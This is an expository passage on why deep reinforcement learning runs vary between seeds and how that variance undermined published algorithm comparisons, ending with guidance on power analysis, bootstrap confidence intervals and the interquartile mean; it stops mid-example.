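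Most of the remaining variance came from tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent gets no reward until it is close to the goal. DrQ-v2 has two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, which helps avoid overestimating rewards but can also make the agent underestimate a reward it has rarely seen. Bjorck and colleagues trained the critics with the average of the two predictions instead, and kept the lower one for training the actor. Together with longer visual training, this brought the average standard deviation over the 21 tasks to less than a third of the original. This threefold reduction was tested less independently than the earlier twofold one, because they chose these last two changes after seeing which of the 21 tasks still varied most.

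The study covers one agent and one family of tasks. Bjorck and colleagues say that which remedies work probably depends on the algorithm, and a later experiment supports this.

### A larger test with PPO and SAC

Tanaka and Mahmood applied penultimate normalization, layer normalization, and both together to PPO and SAC. They used the same 59 tasks as their survey of run-to-run variance, again with 100 runs per task, and left all other settings unchanged. For each task, they divided the modified algorithm's IPR-90 by the original's. A ratio below 1 could mean that every run now failed, so they also compared median scores.

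For PPO, normalization generally either narrowed the spread with little loss of performance or raised performance. The combination worked best. On the finger-spin task, for example, it brought the good and bad runs visibly closer together. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew.

Tanaka and Mahmood caution that they kept the default hyperparameters chosen for the versions without normalization. SAC might benefit from normalization after retuning. Their experiments still show what happens when someone adds normalization to a standard program and changes nothing else.

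Saturation may also have rarely been a problem for SAC, leaving a cure for it little to fix, though the experiment didn't test this. The PPO networks used tanh in their hidden layers, where large inputs flatten the slope just as they do at the output. The SAC networks used ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and so can't saturate on large ones. SAC also rewards its policy for staying random, which discourages it from settling on full-force actions.

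### Noisy neighborhoods

Saturation explains runs that never start learning. Other runs learn well and then suddenly score badly. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023), Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues traced such drops to the return landscape, which maps the policy's weights to the return they earn. They found that training often passes through what they call noisy neighborhoods, where policies with almost identical weights earn very different returns.

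They took 600 policies from PPO, SAC and TD3 (another actor-critic algorithm), with 10 checkpoints from each of 20 runs per algorithm. They applied 1,000 separate single updates to each policy, each with a different batch, and tested every resulting policy in a simulated robot task. The policies took no random actions, the simulator was deterministic, and every test began from the same state, so only the update could change the return.

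The 1,000 returns form the policy's post-update return distribution. Among policies with the same average return, some had narrow distributions and others had a long tail of failures. To measure the tail, Rahn and colleagues counted how often an update left the return below half the distribution's most common value. For some policies, about 10% of updates did this.

Rahn and colleagues compared pairs of policies, one successful and one failing, that were each one update away from the same starting policy. The two usually earned reward at the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. The two-legged walker fell over, which ended the episode. The simulated cheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

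Suppose five runs all end at policies where 10% of updates cause a collapse. The chance that at least one of them stops just after a bad update is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Tanaka and Mahmood averaged over each whole run, which removes most of this effect, so noisy neighborhoods probably can't explain much of the spread they measured. Such neighborhoods could still contribute indirectly if the data from a collapse pushed later updates in a worse direction.

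Rahn and colleagues also blended the weights of pairs of policies in varying proportions. When both policies came from the same run, the blends nearly always performed acceptably, even when the two were at least 100,000 updates apart. Blends of policies from different runs often earned less than a tenth of the weaker policy's return. Rahn and colleagues conjecture that each run specializes in one family of behaviors.

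The collapse is only weak evidence for that, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Averaging their weights would produce a network that doesn't work, even though the two agents behaved identically.

The smooth paths within a run suggested a remedy. Before accepting an update, the program samples many further updates from both the current policy and the proposed one. For each policy, it averages the worst share of the resulting returns, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If the proposed policy's average is lower by more than a set tolerance, the program undoes the update. In tests that began from trained policies, 40 updates with this filter reduced the share of collapses more than 40 ordinary TD3 updates did.

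The filter needs many extra test episodes for every update, which takes a lot of computation even in simulation. On a physical robot, the sampling would mean deliberately trying policies that might make it fall. The experiment also measured how sensitive each policy was to further updates, but it did not establish whether whole runs trained this way would end up closer together.

### Chaos and fractal landscapes

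Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, argue that for some tasks the roughness comes from the physics. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start a tiny distance *d* apart are about *d*·e^(λ*t*) apart after *t* steps, where the number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Discounting, with its factor of γ^*t*, works in the opposite direction. The discounted difference between the trajectories therefore behaves like

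*d* × (γe^λ)^*t*

and it grows with time if λ is greater than −log γ. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.01, so it is enough for the gap between two trajectories to double every 69 steps. The gap can't grow forever, because a robot's joints and speeds have limits, but by then the two trajectories have nothing to do with each other.

Wang and colleagues show that, above this threshold, the difference in return between two nearby policies obeys the bound

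|difference in return| ≤ *C* × |difference in weights|^*p*, where *p* = −log γ / λ

On a smooth landscape, *p* is 1, so making a change in the weights 100 times smaller also makes the bound on the change in return about 100 times smaller. When *p* is below 1, the bound shrinks more slowly. For acrobot with γ = 0.9, Wang and colleagues estimated *p* at about 0.43, at which a change 100 times smaller reduces the bound only about sevenfold. Such a landscape can be fractal, with new jagged detail at every scale. A fractal landscape of this kind has no slope at any point, but PPO and similar methods depend on estimating one.

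Wang and colleagues plotted such landscapes by picking a random policy and moving its weights by tiny amounts in the estimated uphill or downhill direction. The curve was nearly straight for a single pendulum, which isn't chaotic. For the one-legged Hopper, it was nearly straight with γ = 0.8 but jagged with γ = 0.99, the discount factor most researchers use. Acrobot's curve was also jagged at 0.99.

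The theorem bounds how rough a landscape can be, and Wang and colleagues give an example that reaches the bound, but chaos alone doesn't guarantee roughness. If every state earned the same reward, the landscape would be flat even if the motion were chaotic. The theorem also assumes that episodes never end. With a time limit and smooth physics, the landscape is smooth at a fine enough scale, though ripples smaller than a typical update would still mislead training.

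Chaos also can't explain Tanaka and Mahmood's failed PPO runs in pendulum-swingup, because a single pendulum is the smooth case in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Bjorck and colleagues list pendulum-swingup among the tasks with sparse rewards, so it is more likely that the agents in those runs found the reward late or never found it.

Policy gradient methods such as PPO often succeed at chaotic tasks anyway. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, explain this by the random noise in the agent's actions. Training optimizes the average return over all the actions the policy might take, and averaging smooths out ripples. If the noise has standard deviation σ, it shrinks a ripple of wavelength *w* in the action by a factor of

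e^(−2π²σ²/*w*²)

Averaging over noise of 0.05 removes more than 99% of the height of a ripple with wavelength 0.1, while noise of 0.005 leaves 95% of it. But the same averaging also removes narrow peaks, even when one of them is the best solution. This smoothing is mathematically equivalent to heat spreading through a material, and reducing the noise toward zero is like running that process backward, where tiny differences can lead to entirely different results.

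Wang and colleagues tested four noise levels, with five runs each, on a task in which Hopper has to stand still. Training went well at 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005, where the landscape was still jagged, and at 5, where the noise was too large. Near the successful policy, the landscape was smooth even without noise, because a hopper that stands stably no longer moves chaotically. Roughness therefore depends partly on the policy, and training can reach policies where the landscape is smoother.

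Smoothing can also hurt performance, as Wang and colleagues found with a simulated drone. The drone stays level only if both propellers push equally hard, so the best policy sits at a narrow peak in performance. When they started training from that policy, performance dropped after the first round of updates and never recovered.

### Penalizing extreme outcomes

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a way to avoid noisy neighborhoods that takes less computation than testing every update. They replaced PPO's ordinary critic, which predicts only the expected return, with one that predicts a distribution of returns, and used the shape of that distribution to guide training.

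PPO updates its policy using the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the critic expected. Jabs and colleagues subtracted a penalty from it:

new advantage = advantage − *w* × kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. A second version used skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Both penalties give the agent an incentive to avoid situations where the critic predicts extreme outcomes, including extremely good ones.

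They trained ten agents per method on each of four simulated robots for 60 million steps, and compared the results with ordinary PPO and with Rahn and colleagues' filter. The figures are the standard deviation of returns after one more update, averaged over the ten agents.

| Robot | PPO | Filter on updates | Distribution critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
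| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D and by 27% on Ant, and Jabs and colleagues describe its returns as comparable to PPO's. On HalfCheetah it increased the spread by 56%, and every other alternative to PPO, including the filter, was also worse there. The new critic was of little use without the penalty, since on its own it made Walker2D considerably less stable.

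Jabs and colleagues had predicted that the penalty would help where PPO's critic tracks the real returns poorly. The correlation between the critic's estimates and the real returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, about 0.5 on Ant and Hopper, and 0.2 on Walker2D. HalfCheetah fits the prediction, as it had the highest correlation and was the only robot on which plain PPO did best. But Ant and Hopper improved by very different amounts despite having almost the same correlation. Four robots aren't enough to show that a user can decide in advance from the correlation whether to apply the penalty.

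As with the filter, these numbers measure how much one agent's return changes with its next update. They don't measure how much agents differ from each other, since ten agents could each be very stable and still have settled at ten different levels of return.

### Inherent or repairable

Wang and colleagues (2023) present fractal landscapes as an inherent limitation of policy gradient methods. Bjorck and colleagues conclude that high variance is not necessarily inherent to reinforcement learning, and their evidence is better than Wang's for runs that fail outright. Changes to the agent cut the standard deviation from 350 to 6 on the same walking task, so most of the original variance came from the agent's design. Tanaka and Mahmood's survey also suggests that design matters, since TD-MPC's runs differed much less than PPO's on the same 21 tasks.

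No single fix works in every case, though. Normalization helped DrQ-v2 and PPO but mostly not SAC, and the kurtosis penalty helped on three robots and hurt on the fourth. Each remedy targets a particular fault, so it can help only where that fault causes much of the variance. Researchers who want more consistent runs therefore have to examine the failed ones first, as Bjorck and colleagues did when they plotted the size of the actions.

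Some variation will remain as long as agents have to discover rewards by chance, but better exploration can reduce it. In the hidden-object example, raising the chance of success from 1% to 3% per episode would cut the share of runs that had not yet succeeded after 200 episodes from 13% to 0.2%.

A smaller spread does not always mean progress. If every run used to fail on a task and an improvement lets half of them succeed, the variance rises sharply. In *Beyond Success Rates*, the more successful settings often varied more for two of the four offline algorithms. For a third, the more successful settings varied less on two of the tasks.

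## Published comparisons that more runs called into question

When runs of a single algorithm differ this much, a new algorithm can appear to beat an old one only because its few runs went well. Islam, Henderson and colleagues raised this problem for simulated robots in a 2017 workshop paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. They studied TRPO and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method), which other papers often used as baselines. The shape of the policy network alone could change either algorithm's results considerably. Henderson and colleagues then tested how much two sets of results could differ by chance alone.

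### Ten runs split in two

"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" (Henderson et al., 2018) reports ten TRPO training runs on HalfCheetah that differed only in their random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the runs behind them, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. By the usual standard of p < 0.05, a researcher would have concluded that one group performed better.

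Both groups came from the same algorithm, so the apparent difference between them was a false alarm. The strength of this evidence depends on how Henderson and colleagues chose the groups. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and someone who checked them all could choose the split that puts the five best runs together. Henderson and colleagues write in their supplement that they divided the runs at random, but they don't say whether they kept the first division they drew.

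A random division rarely gives such an extreme result. With five runs per group, t can't exceed about 5.7 unless every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other. Only one of the 126 possible divisions separates the runs this way, so the chance of drawing it at any given point in training is 0.8%. The supplement shows the same exercise for both TRPO and DDPG in two environments, and the chance of at least one such split in four tries is about 3%.

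The two reported numbers also don't fit a single t-test. With five runs in each group, t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Henderson and colleagues describe the result as an average over all of training, so they probably averaged t and p separately across many points on the curves. A p-value averaged this way doesn't have its usual meaning. The experiment is good evidence that an average of five runs can be badly misleading, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens.

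A more typical case from the same paper compares two different algorithms, ACKTR and DDPG. On a simulated two-legged walker, ACKTR's average return was 44% higher than DDPG's, with five runs each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −81% to +112%, so the data were also compatible with ACKTR being much worse.

Henderson and colleagues also compared three public implementations of TRPO. On HalfCheetah, with the same size of policy network and five runs each, the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. A new method that scored 1,000 would beat two of these and lose badly to the third. The implementations differed in some details that papers often leave out. More runs would not remove this problem, because they would only measure each implementation's average more precisely.

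### Reporting the best runs

The supplement also lists how many runs seven earlier papers used. One paper averaged its best five runs, and another its best two or three. The other five used between three and nine runs, most often five. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) also criticizes averaging only the best runs.

Reporting only the best runs can greatly distort a result. In the earlier invented example, 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, so the true average is 560. A researcher might train ten agents and report only the best five. In 95% of such experiments, at least five agents score 800, so the reported average is exactly 800, with no spread.

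Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that training *N* agents and keeping the best is a different algorithm from training one. Training *N* agents once gives only a single run of that algorithm, so they reject the defense that reporting only the best result is acceptable because an engineer may well use only the best agent. A proper test would repeat the whole procedure several times and give competing algorithms the same number of attempts.

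Choosing which tasks to report can have a similar effect. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,255 for TRPO. On Hopper, which falls over easily, TRPO did better, averaging 2,965 to DDPG's 1,632. A paper that reported only HalfCheetah would make DDPG look like the clear winner.

### Imitating papers with 100 runs per game

Agarwal and colleagues produced much stronger evidence than a single split of ten runs. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs per game.

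Agarwal and colleagues chose five influential algorithms, all of which build on Rainbow. DER and OTR are versions of Rainbow adjusted to learn from little data, while DrQ, CURL and SPR add techniques for learning more from each screen image. They trained each algorithm 100 times on every game and tested each trained agent on 100 episodes. Counting some extra variants, the total was 18,200 runs, which took the equivalent of 2,400 to 3,600 days on one graphics processor.

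Scores on this benchmark are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Researchers usually average the runs for each game and then take the median of the 26 averages, so that one game with a very high score doesn't dominate the result. To imitate a published paper, Agarwal and colleagues randomly drew some of the 100 scores for each game, calculated the median, and repeated this 100,000 times. For each game, they drew as many scores as the original paper had runs: five for DER, OTR and DrQ, ten for SPR, and 20 for CURL.

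The medians varied widely from one imitation paper to the next, and some published medians were far above or below the average across the imitations. OTR ranked ahead of DER in the original papers, but the larger set of runs suggested that DER may be the better algorithm.

Luck may not fully explain that reversal. Agarwal and colleagues had to write their own versions of DER and OTR because no public code was available. They also changed a setting in DER so that its updates counted the next 10 rewards directly instead of the next 20, which may have helped DER. The distributions are wide enough to show that five runs could not establish the ranking, but they don't show that more runs would have reversed the original result.

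Another of their tests avoids this difficulty by comparing an algorithm with itself. They repeatedly drew two sets of runs from the same 100 SPR runs and calculated how much better one set appeared to be. Even when each set contained 100 runs per game, the two medians could differ by 20%. Repeating the draws showed how large the differences tend to be, whereas Henderson and colleagues' similar experiment with TRPO used a single split, which showed only that a large difference was possible.

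Small samples can also hide a real improvement. With 5 to 15 runs per game, SPR's advantage over DER was not statistically significant, but more runs showed that it was real.

### Bias in the median

Agarwal and colleagues found that the median of the game averages is biased when there are few runs, so errors in the medians don't fully cancel out over many papers.

For example, in an invented benchmark of three games, an algorithm always scores 0.2 on the first game and 0.3 on the second. On the third, one run in four scores 2 and the others score 0, so the true average is 0.5. The median of the three true averages is 0.3.

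With a single run per game, the third game scores 0 three-quarters of the time. The three scores are then 0, 0.2 and 0.3, with a median of 0.2. Otherwise the median is 0.3, as it should be. The expected median is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.225

With five runs per game, the chance that all five fail on the third game is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The expected median rises to 0.276 and approaches 0.3 only as the number of runs grows. The mean over the three games has no such bias because its expected value is the same for any number of runs.

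The median is too low in this example, but it would be too high if an unreliable game usually ranked above the middle and had a true average below it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03 points, about 36% of SPR's average gain of 0.08 over a version of DrQ with standard exploration settings. A comparison of two algorithms with five runs each can therefore favor one of them on average, even if the experimenter does nothing wrong.

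### CURL's apparent gain

CURL's published result came from 20 runs, more than any of the other four algorithms had, but its scoring was a problem. The CURL paper tested performance ten times during training and reported the highest result, whereas the usual practice is to score an agent at the end of training.

The highest of several noisy measurements is usually above the true average. If ten test scores were independent and normally distributed with the same mean, the highest would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above that mean. Successive test scores of a single agent tend to be correlated, so the real bias is probably smaller. But it is upward in every run, so averaging 20 runs does not remove it.

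When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the way CURL had been scored, DER's results rose from below those published for CURL to far above them. When they scored both algorithms at the end of training, the evidence strongly favored DER, so the published comparison had probably ranked the two in the wrong order.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined SUNRISE, another algorithm whose published scores were higher than DER's. Its developers had tried eight hyperparameter settings with three runs each, then picked the best setting separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues repeated this procedure with DER, but varied only a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect, so all eight settings were identical. Picking the best of the eight still raised DER's score enough to account for much of SUNRISE's advantage.

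A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. If runs on a game follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an average of three runs has a standard deviation of σ/√3. The best of eight such averages is, on average, 1.42 of these standard deviations too high:

1.42 × σ/√3 ≈ 0.82σ

So if runs typically varied by 30% of their average, choosing among eight identical settings would add about 25% to the reported score.

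### The 200-million-frame benchmark

Atari 100k gives agents little time to learn, which may make luck more important. Agarwal and colleagues also reanalyzed the standard Atari benchmark, in which agents train for 200 million frames per game. They used existing runs for 55 games. Most algorithms had five runs per game, but one had three and another had 11.

When Agarwal and colleagues added confidence intervals, some well-known improvements looked less certain. M-IQN, an algorithm that learns a distribution of returns, had a better published median than Rainbow, but their intervals overlapped strikingly. Researchers also regarded C51, an earlier algorithm of the same kind, as substantially better than DQN. But its interval overlapped considerably with that of a DQN agent trained with Adam, a newer rule for adjusting network weights. Part of C51's reputation may therefore rest on a comparison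 with an outdated version of DQN.

The order of the algorithms also changed with the summary statistic. M-IQN and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game, both scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. With 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing every game at human level. Such a score has little effect on the median, but neither do very low scores on an algorithm's worst games. The median could stay the same if the scores on nearly half the games fell to zero.

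Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that two algorithms perform equally well. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference between the algorithms excludes zero, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating the difference directly when intervals overlap. For Atari at 200 million frames, the overlaps show that the existing runs may not be enough to establish the claimed ranking, but they don't show that the ranking is wrong.

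Larger advances have held up better. The original Rainbow paper used only one run per game, which could not show how reliable Rainbow's lead over DQN was. The lead was still clear when Tanaka and Mahmood compared many more runs.

### The DeepMind Control Suite

Papers on learning to control robots from images often compared algorithms on the same six Control Suite tasks, after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Agarwal and colleagues collected results for nine algorithms, including versions of CURL, DrQ and SUNRISE. Each one except Dreamer had been presented as an improvement over at least one of the others.

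Agarwal and colleagues resampled the results 200,000 times and ranked the algorithms each time. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have improved on, and the confidence intervals for most of the averages overlapped heavily. The researchers concluded that many of the reported improvements came from randomness in the experiments, and they found similar problems in comparisons on Procgen.

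The runs don't establish that the improvements are real, but some could be, as SPR's advantage over DER was, so "spurious" is a little too strong. The results do undermine a chain of papers in which each new method claims to beat the last. If each improvement is uncertain, the newest algorithm may be little better than the first.

### How many runs papers use now

Agarwal and colleagues trace the habit of using five or fewer runs to the introduction of DQN on Atari games, when experiments began to require much more computation. Five runs on each of about 50 games can take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. The number of runs also fell in research on teams of agents. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) reports that researchers used 10 to 20 runs on an older StarCraft benchmark but only around five after a StarCraft II version appeared.

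Researchers kept publishing results from only a few runs after Henderson and colleagues' warning. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, checked the deep reinforcement learning papers from ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 18 that used MuJoCo tasks, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten. These papers came out almost five years after Henderson and colleagues split ten TRPO runs, and they used the same family of simulated robots.

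Later reviews found little improvement. *How much can change in a year?* (2023) added 29 recent papers to a database of multi-agent research and found that many still left out details needed to repeat their tests. The published scores of QMIX, a standard baseline, still varied widely between papers. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) reviewed work on teams of agents that learn from recorded data and found that papers most often used five seeds, and that some did not report the number.

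Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022. Of these, 131 compared the performance of at least two methods, so unreliable comparisons would affect most of the field, although the survey did not count runs. They write that few researchers have adopted the more rigorous methods that critics recommend, and blame the added complexity and cost. They argue that researchers should support an idea with controlled experiments on why an algorithm works, as well as performance comparisons. About 35% of the surveyed papers included such an experiment.

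The number of runs still varies widely among papers from 2026. Tanaka and Mahmood used 100 runs per task. *CRAX* reports ten in its main results, after three left the order of its algorithms unclear. *RL-IF* (2026), which traces how training data influence an agent, used at least three seeds in every experiment. These examples may not reflect the average for the whole field.

How researchers report uncertainty seems to have changed more than how many runs they use. Since 2021, the NeurIPS submission checklist has asked authors whether they report error bars, and *RL-IF* states in response to a question of this kind that it gives standard errors. Tanaka and Mahmood say that one of the intervals Agarwal and colleagues recommended is among the most popular measures of uncertainty. An error bar from three runs is better than none, but it may be quite wrong.

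Research on language models has similar problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) concludes that many recent findings may be too optimistic. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdraws one of its earlier claims after five new runs gave very different results.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to design new reinforcement learning algorithms, and its main table covers 26 tasks with three seeds each. The paper lists the result for every seed, so readers can see that one of the largest gains, on a robot pick-and-place task, came from a single success in three runs. The "±" in the table is the standard deviation of the three scores, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. The usual estimate for a small sample divides by two and would be 22% larger.

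For one task the paper also gives results from ten seeds. The original algorithm scored −200 in every run. The new one averaged −144.9, but two of its ten runs also scored −200. A random sample of three of those ten runs would have a 47% chance of including neither of those two.

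## How many runs a comparison needs and how to report them

A researcher can estimate how many runs a comparison needs before starting it. Henderson and colleagues suggested doing this with power analysis, which takes into account how much runs vary and the smallest difference worth detecting.

### Deriving the number of runs

Researchers comparing two algorithms can get a false positive, finding a difference when the algorithms perform equally well on average, or they can miss a real difference. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually accept a 5% false positive rate and aim for 80% power, so they would miss a difference of that size one time in five.

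Suppose each algorithm gets *n* runs, and its scores have a standard deviation of *s* between runs. The average of *n* runs has a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2*s*²/*n* and a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*).

If the algorithms are equally good, the observed difference will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero 5% of the time. A test with a 5% false positive rate therefore sets its threshold at *z*₁ = 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is *d*, observed differences cluster around *d*, and 80% of them lie above a point *z*₂ = 0.84 standard errors below it. The test has 80% power when this point coincides with the threshold:

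*d* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × *s*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² *s*² / *d*²

With these values of *z*₁ and *z*₂, *n* is about 15.7 × *s*²/*d*². The table applies this formula to scores from 0 to 100. A standard deviation of 5 points (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1) lies between the averages for TD-MPC and SAC in Tanaka and Mahmood's survey, and 11 points is the average for PPO.

| True difference | Runs per algorithm if *s* = 5 points | Runs per algorithm if *s* = 11 points |
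|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 76 |
| 3 points | 44 | 212 |
| 2 points | 99 | 475 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of runs to a quarter, so anything that makes training more consistent also reduces how many runs later experiments need.

The formula agrees well with simulations in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019). When scores followed a bell curve and the true difference was one standard deviation, a standard test detected it 27% of the time with 5 runs per algorithm, 55% with 10 and 86% with 20.

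Small experiments also overestimate the differences they detect. With five runs per algorithm, a difference must be at least 1.46 times the measured standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true gain is one standard deviation, a significant result will usually overestimate it by about 50% or more.

### Pilot runs and failed assumptions

The standard deviation *s* is rarely known in advance, so researchers estimate it from a pilot study. *How Many Random Seeds?* compares two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah as an example. One version explores by adding noise to its actions and the other to its network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990.

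If the true difference were 1,382, as in the pilot, an experiment with five runs each would miss it 51% of the time. Ten runs each would reduce that to 19%. These figures assume a one-sided test, which needs fewer runs than a two-sided test. The two-sided formula above gives 12. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant.

A five-run pilot is a weak basis for planning because it can easily underestimate *s*. In another example from the same paper, 17 runs per algorithm were needed, but a pilot that underestimated the standard deviation by 40% led to a plan of seven, which would have detected the difference only about half the time. The paper advises doing more runs than the calculation gives.

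The false positive rate can also be higher than intended. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of five runs of the same DDPG program differed significantly, with a p-value of 0.031. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the algorithms were equally good. To measure how often such mistakes happen, the paper repeatedly compared two random groups drawn from 42 runs of a single algorithm. With small groups, a test based on bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the runs, found a difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different standard deviations, also had a false positive rate slightly above 5%, perhaps because the distribution of scores had two peaks.

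Colas and colleagues later compared six statistical tests on simulated scores and on 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the runs, produced many false positives when one algorithm's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric. It was detecting the difference in shape even though the medians were equal, and the false positive rate rose with more runs. Textbooks often recommend this test for data that don't follow a bell curve.

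Welch's t-test was the most robust, though its false positive rate reached about 10% when one set of scores was skewed. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend using it with a stricter significance threshold, such as 1%. In the formula, a 1% threshold raises *z*₁ to 2.58 and increases the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point gain from 16 to 24.

Testing several algorithms against one baseline also needs a stricter significance threshold. With five independent tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test would use 1%, which again requires 24 runs.

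Their advice on the number of runs is less consistent. For a difference of half a standard deviation, they recommend about 100 runs, while the formula gives 63. They probably chose 100 because they simulated 50 and 100 runs but nothing in between. SAC beat TD3 by 0.93 standard deviations, and they estimate that 10 to 15 runs would detect this difference with 80% power. That seems too low, since the formula gives 19 and, in their own simulations, ten runs detected a slightly larger difference only about half the time.

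### Significance tests and yes-or-no answers

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether because the tests reduce a result to "significant" or "not significant". Readers often take "not significant" to mean that there is no difference, when the experiment may have had too few runs to detect one. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant.

Readers also tend to misunderstand the p-value. At a threshold of 0.05, more than 5% of significant results can be wrong. If 100 of 1,000 comparisons involve a real difference of one standard deviation, a test with 80% power detects 80 of them. It also gives 45 false positives among the other 900, so more than a third of its significant results are wrong. With five runs per algorithm, power is only 27%, so the test detects 27 of the real differences and 62% of its significant results are wrong. Patterson and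 colleagues cite simulations in which, under sensible assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an error rate of up to 26%.

A better summary is the difference between the two algorithms with a 95% confidence interval. With 16 runs each and *s* = 5 points, the interval extends about 3.5 points on each side of the observed difference. It shows whether the difference is statistically significant, as a test would, and also how large or small the gain might be. When Agarwal and colleagues used five runs per game on Atari 100k, the interval for the gain in median score from DER to their version of DrQ was 0.01 to 0.21. That gain is statistically significant, but it could be negligible or very large.

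Power analysis is still useful for a researcher who reports only intervals, because it shows beforehand whether the planned experiment can answer the question.

### The stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues designed their tools for benchmarks with many tasks and three to ten runs on each. They calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing runs to estimate how much a result would change if the experiment were repeated.

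Suppose an algorithm scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in three runs on task A, and 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 on task B. The overall average is 0.55. To compute a confidence interval for this average, a program draws three scores from task A, putting each one back before the next draw, and might get 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. It does the same for task B and might get 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The average of these six scores is 0.48. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the averages is the 95% confidence interval.

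A stratified bootstrap resamples runs from each task separately. Otherwise one resample might contain five runs of the easy task and one of the hard task, and the interval would partly measure how much the tasks differ. The tasks stay the same in every resample, so the interval doesn't cover how the algorithm might do on other tasks.

Bootstrap confidence intervals are too narrow when there are very few runs, because resampling *n* runs per task reproduces only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the usual variance estimate. Averaged over many tasks, a nominal 95% interval for the mean would contain the true value about 89% of the time with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Agarwal and colleagues tested the bootstrap by drawing 10,000 sets of runs from 200 DER runs per game. The intervals were too narrow with three runs per game and reliable with about ten or more.

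A comparison on a single task needs more runs, because errors can't average out across tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found that confidence intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were too few. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs for a bootstrap test. In the earlier invented example, where 70% of runs score 800 and the rest fail, a sample of three successful runs would give a bootstrap interval from 800 to 800.

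Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, did very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and in their sample of ten, several kinds of confidence interval missed the true average. They found that about 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval. That seems optimistic, because 20 runs still have a 36% chance of including no failures.

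Intervals that make fewer assumptions are safer but can be too wide to be useful. Patterson and colleagues tried one such method, the sample Bernstein interval, on the same task. It needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, while the bootstrap needed 30.

### The interquartile mean

A benchmark also needs a way to combine scores from different tasks. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They recommend it because the mean is sensitive to outliers and the median is biased.

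Suppose four runs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one task, and 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 5.0 on another. Dropping the two lowest and the two highest leaves

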